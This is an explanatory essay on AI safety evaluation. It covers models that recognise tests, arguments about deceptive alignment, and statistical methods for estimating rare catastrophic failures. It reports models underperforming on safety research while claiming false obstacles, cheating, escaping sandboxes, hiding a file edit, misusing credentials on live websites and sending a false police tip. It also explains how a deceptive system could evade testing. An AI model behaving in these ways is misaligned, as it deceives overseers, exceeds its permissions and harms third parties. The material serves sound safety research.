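OpenAI found covert misconduct that it had not set out to create. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its findings in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers noticed that when the model worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In a coding test with otherwise matched tasks, it completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when described as capabilities work. In most of the sessions that first caught the researchers' attention,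 the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform.

This looks alarming, but it has a simpler possible explanation than sabotage. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model treats the tasks as dubious but avoids refusing them openly. Telling it to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits that explanation. Nothing suggests that the model was waiting for an opportunity, although it was hiding something.

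### Models that recognise tests

A system that waits for a real opportunity must be able to tell one from a test, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

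A representative test should use the same mix of inputs that the system will meet in deployment. Developers can copy customers' requests word for word and still fall short, because small inconsistencies in the surrounding files or tools may reveal that the situation is artificial. If the model reacts to these clues, they count as part of the input, and they are much more common in testing than in deployment.

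Suppose a developer runs a million tests without a failure, but the model doesn't suspect it is being tested in only 4% of them. Only those 40,000 tests are direct evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. By the rule of three, they show with 95% confidence that its failure rate in that condition is below about 75 per million, whereas the full million would have given a bound of 3 per million. Even the weaker bound is optimistic, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

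Researchers can look inside a model for unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models represent this suspicion internally and that linear probes, a simple measuring tool, can detect it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 in its own behavioural audits, and cheema (2026) gives the results in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5.

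Yet cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how those choices changed. That information matters most, because a model whose reasoning constantly mentions tests would not be a problem for testers if it acted the same way regardless. The post calls this property evaluation invariance.

There is some evidence that recent models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The work, which peralice describes as tentative, took a couple of days and used one task, chosen because it seemed especially revealing.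 If the result holds more widely, a test that the newer model can easily recognise could understate its rate of cheating by a factor of nearly five.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study that found a difference in the other direction, with models respecting warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the study covered six models, and their success rates were between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower in the tests. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

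The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain part of this difference. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warnings for an attack. The researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, the models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong rates.

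Models also mistake reality for a test. During an evaluation of its hacking ability in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that in simulations of the situation, the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model believed nothing was real.

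These mistakes support the Alignment Research Center's argument in one respect, because they show that a very capable model can still misjudge whether its situation is real. But the argument requires a deceptive system to mistake a test for a real situation, and Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake. A deceptive system that mistook a real opportunity for a test would behave well, and nobody would learn anything about its goals.

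Good tests may still be possible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, acting as research assistants at an AI company, would sabotage safety research. None of the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, could reliably tell the scenarios from real deployment data. But those models are now old, and OpenAI warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may be obviously artificial to the next.

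### Wheaton's case that deceptive alignment is unlikely

A model can recognise tests without having a hidden goal to protect. In 2023 Wheaton argued that deceptive alignment has less than a 1% chance of arising by default in transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly.

Wheaton assumes that developers will first pre-train a model to predict vast amounts of text, then fine-tune it with human feedback on many kinds of task so that it follows instructions within ethical limits. He calls this intended goal the base goal. To become deceptively aligned, a model must pursue goals, care about results beyond the current training episode, understand the base goal, and know that it is a model in training whose behaviour affects how training changes it. He calls this last property situational awareness. His argument depends mainly on the order in which the four properties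 develop.

His first premise is that pre-training is very unlikely to produce long-term goals or situational awareness. The training algorithm scores each predicted word separately, so it doesn't reward a model for doing worse on one word to do better on a later one. It also makes only small changes that improve performance immediately. Developing either property helps a model deceive its trainers only if the model already has the other. Wheaton concludes that the usefulness of these properties for deception would not lead the algorithm to produce them.

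But a model could develop either property for some other reason. OpenAI found that o3 and later OpenAI models reasoned more about how they would be graded and overseen as reinforcement learning aimed at their capabilities continued, both in games and in tests of alignment and ability. This happened after pre-training, so Wheaton's premise may be true as stated, but it is much less reassuring if later training supplies the missing awareness anyway. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

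Wheaton's second premise is that a model will understand the base goal before it strongly pursues any goal of its own. Pre-training already gives it concepts such as following directions and behaving ethically, so fine-tuning only has to direct it towards them. Whenever a wrong goal would lead to a different action than the base goal, training will reward the action that fits the base goal. Wheaton points out that deceptive alignment requires such cases, because a model whose own goal always led it to the rewarded action would have no need to pretend. A model that has simply misunderstood the base goal cannot be deceptive either, since it is trying to do what it thinks its trainers want.

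This argument is strong if the rewards track the base goal, but in practice they track the reviewers' judgment. When reviewers mark down safe composite beams, training favours "propose designs that reviewers pass" over "propose safe designs", however well the assistant understands the difference. Wheaton treats models that pursue reward directly as a separate danger and leaves them out of his estimate. That is a fair way to define the question, but his 1% then covers only part of the worry about models that behave well for the wrong reasons.

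The corrective examples may also be scarce, as they were for the composite beams. Winning the reviewers' approval seems an obvious example of a wrong goal that would so rarely conflict with varied training data, though Wheaton finds such a goal hard to imagine.

His third premise is that a model will understand the base goal long before its goals become long-term, even if it acquires a wrong goal early. In the meantime it has no reason to hide the wrong goal, so training can correct it. The training algorithm improves performance on the current batch of examples and gives no credit for benefits in later episodes. Wheaton thinks that training a model to care about results years away would probably take years of data, and that developers will start with shorter tasks, which are easier. Shah's doubts about long-term aims rest on similar reasoning.

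Wheaton does expect developers to train models for long-term goals eventually. His argument therefore requires the model's goal to be right by then, and Carlsmith's point about commercial demand is a reason to think that will be soon. But deception may not require such distant goals. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as an expected result of training models to trade off competing objectives. It compares a scheming model to a stock trader who earns more by breaking the law and covering the tracks. A trader could do that just for this year's bonus. Short-term deception is therefore much easier to explain than a model that behaves perfectly for years before it acts.

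Wheaton also distrusted the experimental evidence available at the time, because researchers had deliberately created the misaligned models. The same objection applies to *Sleeper Agents*. The only accidental case he knew of came from a simulation of evolution. The test environment penalised organisms that reproduced quickly, while the main environment rewarded them, so the organisms evolved to behave differently in each. Wheaton argued that developers do not train AI systems towards opposite goals in testing and in use, and that if they keep training a system after its release, they push it in the same direction as before.

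Some later findings by developers support him. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes early versions of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. In one case the model gave itself permission to edit a file it should not have touched and then removed the evidence. Its internal activity suggested that it knew it was hiding something. But Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming.

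The strength of this evidence depends on whether the tests could have caught a scheming model. Redwood Research proposes measuring models' ability to evade detection and using the result to decide how far to trust a clean assessment. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence that older models weren't scheming, since they would probably have done it clumsily, but it is weaker evidence about the newest models.

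Wheaton's figure is an overall judgement, and modest changes to his premises can alter it greatly. If a model has a 10% chance of acquiring a wrong goal before it understands the base goal, and that goal then has a 10% chance of becoming long-term before training corrects it, the combined chance is 1%. Raising each chance to 30% makes the combined chance 9%.

He concludes that if deceptive alignment is this unlikely, researchers should move effort towards governance, the risks from having many competing AI systems, and models that pursue reward directly. But even if the chance is only 1%, that shift may not be justified. In the earlier comparison, the model that fails by choice causes ten million failures in ten billion uses, and the model that fails by chance causes about 100. A 1% chance of having built the first model therefore amounts to 100,000 expected failures. The two risks would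 be equal only if the chance of deceptive alignment were one in 100,000. This comparison assumes that real opportunities are common and that nobody intervenes after the first failure. Challenging those assumptions would make a stronger case for moving the effort than arguing over whether the figure is 1% or 9%.

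## Estimating failures too rare to observe in testing

A million tests without a failure are weak evidence about a failure that occurs once in a hundred million requests, whether it is accidental or deliberate. Researchers have therefore tried to learn more from each test. Some search harder for failures, while others try to estimate how common failures are before observing any.

### Adversarial training

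In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to train a system that would almost never fail at a simple task. A language model reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimates the chance that the new sentence describes an injury to a character, and a filter discards the sentence if the estimate is too high. A sentence that describes an injury and gets through the filter counts as a catastrophe.

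After training the classifier on ordinary stories, the team attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one. Contractors first wrote stories by hand to fool it. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased these stories. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate.

Contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes on average to fool the final classifier, compared with 13 for the original. Without the tool, they needed 44 minutes instead of 20. The team could also make the filter very strict without noticeably reducing the quality of the stories. The filter discarded any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury, including about a quarter of harmless sentences.

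On ordinary stories, however, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Such small counts cannot rule out a modest improvement, but the makers of the engineering assistant need failure rates to fall by factors of thousands. Even if doubling the time attackers need halves their chance of success, that adds only 0.3 of a nine of reliability.

Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) later wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team's first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not made the failures found by random sampling any rarer, and it had not eliminated blatant failures. In about 40 minutes, a colleague using the tool wrote a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise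 signs of the team's own attacks.

He left open the possibility that adversarial training can work, because the models were small, most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, and the team retrained the classifier too rarely. He also thought the task was a poor stand-in for the failures that worried the team most, because a model that is doing its best can easily overlook an injury. He wanted future experiments to use catastrophes that only a competent model could cause. The project therefore mostly tested whether search can fix a brittle system, and it made little progress even on that problem.

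### Extending a line from the worst test results

Developers learn very little from a search that finds no failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues, gets more information from such tests by measuring how close each one came to a failure.

In the paper, a request's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. Researchers can sometimes calculate this probability without seeing the behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can multiply the probabilities of the words in a particular sentence to get the chance that the model will write it, even if that chance is one in a billion.

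The next step is to convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. For many kinds of data, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, predicts that at high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

which is a straight line. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the scores they expect among many more requests.

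Suppose the assistant's makers test 1,000 requests and, for simplicity, draw the line through two points instead of ten. One request in a hundred has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a catastrophic design, and one in a thousand has at least a one-in-a-million chance. The score rises by about 0.41 between these points, so on the line it rises by another 0.41 with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

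| Riskiest request in | Score ψ | Chance of a catastrophic design |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −3.03 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 (tested) | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 million (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

If the makers had asked for only one design per request, they would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. But the line implies about a 12% chance of at least one catastrophic design if customers send a million requests.

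The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. If the riskiest request in a thousand had a 1 in 10 million chance of failure instead of 1 in 1 million, the forecast for the riskiest request in a million would drop from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 2,000.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both models from before their final training. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. With 900 test requests and 90,000 later ones, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was less accurate and gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the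 time, compared with 34% for their method.

Across all the experiments, the method could forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many requests as were tested. The behaviours included power-seeking actions, so the method applies to more than accidents. If a model's inclination to seek power varies smoothly from one request to the next, mild signs of it can help predict the worst cases.

Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a keyword within it. This is fast, but a model can give dangerous instructions in many other words. Similarly, the engineering assistant could design a bad storage tank in more ways than its makers could list. They could instead ask for many designs per request and count the bad ones, but this would require much of the computation that the method was meant to avoid.

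### When the line is wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the line that can make these forecasts wrong. One is that the relationship stays nearly straight from the test to deployment. If the riskiest scores climb faster than the line, the forecast is too low, and if they climb more slowly, it is too high.

The other assumption is that the test includes the kinds of request that will be riskiest in deployment. This can be false even if the testers draw their requests from the same mix that customers send. Suppose one request in 50,000 is for a type of dam that the assistant gets catastrophically wrong half the time. A test of 1,000 requests has only about a 2% chance of including such a dam. The makers would probably see the scores in the table above and forecast that the riskiest request in a million will fail one time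 in 60. But a million requests would include about 20 of these dams, and about ten of them would get catastrophic designs. Drawing the line more carefully wouldn't help, because the scores for other requests contain no information about dams.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were also too low on real prompts, for all eleven models they tested. The models ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For prompts, they used messages sent to chatbots and marked as toxic, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low even though Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis shows that random noise tends to raise forecasts made from the ten highest scores. That upward bias may help explain why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were too low only 34% of the time.

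Since a better forecasting method could not supply the missing information, they changed the models. In training, they repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small pretend test and a large pretend deployment. They fitted the line to the small set, measured its error in predicting the highest scores in the large one, and adjusted the model to reduce that error. The danger is that a model can become more predictable by failing more often. When they trained without a safeguard in one experiment, the forecast improved greatly, but the worst failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a risk score.

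They tried it in two artificial settings. In a password game, users try to trick a language model into revealing a secret. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. In the other, an agent crosses a grid, and about one layout in 700 is full of traps. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 on the grid, so the typical error fell roughly eightfold and fourfold.

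In the password game, ordinary safety training, which simply lowered the risk scores, cut the squared error less than sixfold. On the grid, training the agent to do its job better improved the forecast about as much as the new method did, though the new method did better when the researchers corrected each forecast for its usual bias. Ordinary safety training and the new method both made the worst password leaks far less likely. Schwarzer and Niekum also checked whether the leaks had merely moved to later in the reply, where the score would miss them. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

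The gains on real toxic prompts were smaller. The first attempts ruined the models' replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. The largest model trained this way had 8 billion parameters, and the training needs a deployment-sized collection of inputs. The engineering assistant's makers could use the method to better predict failures on dams, but only if their collection was large enough to include some dams.

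### Sampling from an unsafe version

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare event happens by sampling it more often than it would normally occur, then correcting for the oversampling. Angell and colleagues use it in an April 2026 paper to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. Testing each question only once can miss many questions that sometimes get harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

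To avoid needing so many samples, they make a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add it to the activity while the model writes. The unsafe version produces far more harmful answers. Each of these then counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

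estimated risk = average of h(x) × P(x) / Q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, P(x) is the original model's probability of writing x, and Q(x) is the unsafe version's.

Suppose the original assistant gives a harmful answer to some question once in 100,000 tries and the unsafe version does so once in ten. In 500 tries, the unsafe version will give about 50 harmful answers. If each is 10,000 times less likely from the original, each counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful answer, and together they count as 0.005. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 100,000, although 500 tries with the original would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

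This works only if the unsafe version can write every answer the original can. If the original sometimes hides a flaw in a footnote and the unsafe version never does, the estimate will leave out those failures. Angell and colleagues prevent this by blending in the original model's word probabilities, or by letting the original finish an answer that the unsafe version has begun. Every answer is then possible, but a small sample may still miss answers that the unsafe version rarely writes.

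Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000. They checked the results against 10,000 ordinary samples per question, so the comparison is little evidence about accuracy at one in a hundred million. They also found that harmless changes to a question's wording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. To estimate risk across a whole deployment, they extrapolated from the riskiest questions, as Jones and colleagues did, but estimated harm directly instead of using fixed sentences and keywords.

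Schwarzer and Niekum raise the practical objection that deliberately producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. A chatbot's harmful answer can stay in a file, but an unsafe version of an agent that can send messages or run code would need much stricter containment.

### Estimates from inside the network

Angell and colleagues started with a known question and looked for rare answers. Wu and Hilton studied the opposite case, in which the input determines the model's answer and few inputs trigger the answer of interest. They measured how often a particular word was a very small language model's top choice for the next word, given random inputs such as strings of English words or computer code. The words they chose were the top choice for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. To find the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each model. They then allowed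 each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

The importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the chosen word more likely, then correct the estimate to account for the search. They can succeed only if the search finds an input that produces the word, and adversarial training faces the same difficulty.

An alternative called activation extrapolation needs no such input. One version records the model's internal activity just before it chooses a word and splits each record into two parts, one along a direction that favours a target word and one containing everything else. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target word. This method assumes that the two parts vary independently, so the estimate will be wrong if they tend to be high or low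 together in ways the method does not capture.

Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary random sampling. Wu and Hilton still wanted to pursue activation extrapolation because it might work where nobody can find a failing input.

Their ranking depends partly on how they handled estimates of zero, which are common when a search finds nothing. They adjusted every method's results using the known true rates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that nobody would have those rates in practice. They propose a scoring rule that handles zeros and a new method that approaches the rare event in stages. The method keeps the patterns of internal activity that come closest to producing the word, generates variations on them, and repeats. If each stage keeps half the patterns, thirty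 stages reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat Wu and Hilton's activation method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. The older method could do better when underestimates counted as much worse, because it tended to overestimate, which is the safer error when the failure would be a catastrophe. The new method also relies on a simplified model of the network's activity, and if that model is wrong, the estimate will be too.

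### The Alignment Research Center's larger plan

Wu and Hilton looked only at the end of the network, but the Alignment Research Center hopes to follow the calculation through every layer. In the simplest version, researchers describe the inputs with a statistical distribution, work out approximately what distribution this produces in the network's first layer, and continue layer by layer until they reach the catastrophe detector. This gives them an estimate of the probability of catastrophe without running a catastrophic input.

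The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how many samples this could save. Suppose the detector flags a design only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one request in a million. If researchers can see from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities and get 10^−18. They would need about three million samples to measure the conditions separately, compared with about 10^18 to observe all three together. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

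The Center's 2024 note describes two flaws in the layer-by-layer version. One is that it loses track of where information came from. Suppose a network computes some complicated yes-or-no fact about its input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two results match. They always match, but a method that doesn't track their common origin would treat them as two independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of a match.

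The other flaw concerns which patterns of activity the statistical description allows. If it allows patterns that no real input could produce, the estimate may be badly wrong for a network that checks its own work for consistency. If it allows only patterns that real inputs produce, the estimate can be above zero only when some of those inputs cause failures, so the researchers must again search for those inputs.

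The Center has since adopted a more concrete target, the matching sampling principle. The Center conjectures that, for any network, a method given a suitable explanation of the network's structure can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same computing power. The method must deduce the answer from the structure and may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If such a method can match sampling in general, the Center expects it to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

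The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method for simple networks with very wide layers and random connection strengths. Trained networks remain a key open challenge, as do real-world inputs, which no formula describes. This is a large gap, since a random network has no goals and the engineering assistant is dangerous because of what it learned.

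*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Center's current plan as one member sees it. Researchers would record structure in a model as it forms during training, use that record to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and then train the model to lower the estimate. They want to record the structure during training because it might be impossible to recover from the finished network. But he says they do not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

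He is even less hopeful about a related idea, mechanistic anomaly detection. In 2024 the Center planned to strengthen the catastrophe detector by using it to tell whether a design looks safe because it is safe or because the assistant chose it to look safe. The Center has now mostly set the idea aside, and he cannot say how it would work.

The Center has set up a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks, and UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* includes estimating rare, dangerous behaviour in the institute's research agenda. Christiano has returned to lead the Center. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the plan as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that such explanations are practical to find. He puts the chance of achieving the Center's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks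 that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of learning this within 6 to 12 months.

### A system that waits for an opportunity

Suppose the steering assistant recognises every test its makers can devise, and hides an override only when it is sure that a power-grid project is real. At other times, it has no tendency to hide one.

Adversarial training requires inputs that cause failure, which the red team cannot produce here. The assistant gives an honest design in every test, so there is nothing to correct. If the red team did fool it once, training on that case might only make it better at recognizing real opportunities, as apparently happened with the sleeper agents.

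Extrapolation fails for the same reason as with the dams. The test contains no requests that give the assistant a real opportunity, so the line describes only its honest mistakes. The scores could stay flat through every test and then jump when a real opportunity arrives.

Extrapolation could still give a warning in one situation, where the assistant is sometimes unsure whether a project is real and becomes more likely to hide an override as it grows more confident that the project is real. The most convincing tests would then get the highest scores, even if none produced an override. Extrapolation would give no such warning if the assistant acted only above a high threshold of confidence.

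Schwarzer and Niekum's training would not solve the problem either. In one experiment, it improved the forecast about 59-fold even though the tests were drawn only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment from harsher kinds. But their training included samples of the harsher attacks, whereas the assistant's makers have no real opportunities to include in theirs. The training could make the assistant's scores form a perfect line across all their tests without changing how it behaves on a real grid.

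Importance sampling over answers correctly estimates the chance of failure on a test input, but the failure of concern happens on a different input. The makers could take a test request about a power grid, create an unsafe version of the assistant, and collect dozens of designs with hidden overrides. These designs would prove that the assistant can hide an override, but the corrected estimate would be close to zero because the original assistant would not hide one in that test. Importance sampling over inputs, the method Wu and Hilton used, would have to find a request that convinces the assistant it is not being tested, and by assumption nobody can write one.

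The only remaining option is to estimate these failures from the model's internal structure. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers might never try that year, but someone who understood the network could in principle find the part that checks the date and see what it controls. Similarly, an analysis of the steering assistant might show that its honesty depends on whether it thinks a project is real. Nobody can yet do this for a trained network of any importance.

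Even then, the makers would need an input distribution that gives the opportunity a non-negligible probability. The Center's note describes a hypothetical system that waits for someone to solve a specific cryptographic puzzle. The makers could include billions of attempted solutions in their distribution, but almost certainly none would be correct, so even an exact calculation would give a tail risk of practically zero.

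## How often, and how consistently, current models misbehave

Most misconduct by current models is common enough that researchers can count it instead of estimating its frequency from a network's internals. The rate depends on what they divide the count by, so the same kind of misconduct can appear in 80% of the runs of one test and in roughly one in a hundred million of a company's records.

### Cheating when there is a chance to cheat

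In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models. One part measures reward hacking by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent might, for instance, pass an automatic check without doing the work. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself, which makes them a useful check on developers' own figures.

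The tracker's rates cover only runs in scenarios that offer a chance to cheat, so estimating how often a model would cheat in use also requires knowing how often real work offers a similar chance. Gray Swan thinks this happens many times a day and concludes, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero. An agent that met 20 such chances a day would cheat about once every six days at the tracker's lowest rate and 12 or 13 times a day at its highest. With one chance a month, it would cheat about once in ten years at the lowest rate and seven or eight times a year at the highest.

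An average over 25 scenarios can also hide different patterns. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has an average cheating rate of 4%, and so does a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The first model has a specific weakness that its developers could look for and fix, while the second is unreliable in every scenario.

On CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 has an 11% probability of cheating, nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that this was still the lowest rate, with the runner-up, Muse Spark 1.3, at 39%. Opus 5.5 cheats much less than most of its rivals on both benchmarks, but neither can show how often it will cheat on a customer's own work.

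Reported cheating rates also depend on how cheating is defined. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It uses another AI model to label the runs. Because that model may miss some cases, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its figures as lower bounds.

Pressure can make a model misbehave much more often. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a benchmark in which an agent can keep trying a safe method that never works or switch to a harmful shortcut that does. OpenAI's o3, the best-behaved model without pressure, took the shortcut 2.2% of the time. Under maximum pressure the figure rose to 10.5%, and when the researchers also gave the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name, it reached 40.3%, although the models knew that the tool's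 effects had not changed. These models are now old, but the results still show that a tester can honestly report that a model takes harmful shortcuts rarely or often, depending on the test conditions they choose.

### Escaping from a weak sandbox

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a model can run code without affecting anything outside. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and gave the model more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

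The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 amounts to about four scenarios, which could easily be chance. The fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is far too large for that. It is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce a known kind of misconduct within a few releases, at least as their own tests measure it. (Mythos 5.2 also suspected that it was in a test more often than earlier models did, so its rate in real use could be higher.)

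The 3.1% figure comes from situations in which the honest course was usually to give up. Few customers set such tasks on purpose, so Mythos 5.2 presumably breaks out of its sandbox in a much smaller share of ordinary tasks. The figure is a better guide to what the model will do when a customer accidentally sets an impossible task.

### Incidents on real systems

An incident on a real website shows that a model can misbehave outside a test scenario. But a list of incidents doesn't show how often models misbehave, because it doesn't include the total number of times they were used.

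On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published such a list. While reviewing records of its models' behaviour during evaluations and internal use, it had found that Claude models had taken unintended actions on live websites, including sites run by US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one case in which Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool returned an error. The model found a script on the server that would return any file, read the script's own code, and used a flaw in it to run its calculations on the university's machine. In another case, Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file on a local government's map site and used them to reach data that the public normally pays for.

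Anthropic describes most of the cases as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish the task as given. Some look more like slips. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form but stop before the final submission, and it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Haiku also sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, apparently because it was producing example content for a web page and nothing in its instructions forbade submitting forms.

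Anthropic judged the effects minimal, and the press accounts of its report give no rate. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* mentions that Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare abnormal behaviour. The list would include an action whether it appeared once in a thousand runs of a task or in every run. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for getting around the limits on their tools, which suggests that it does not regard the workarounds as unrelated accidents.

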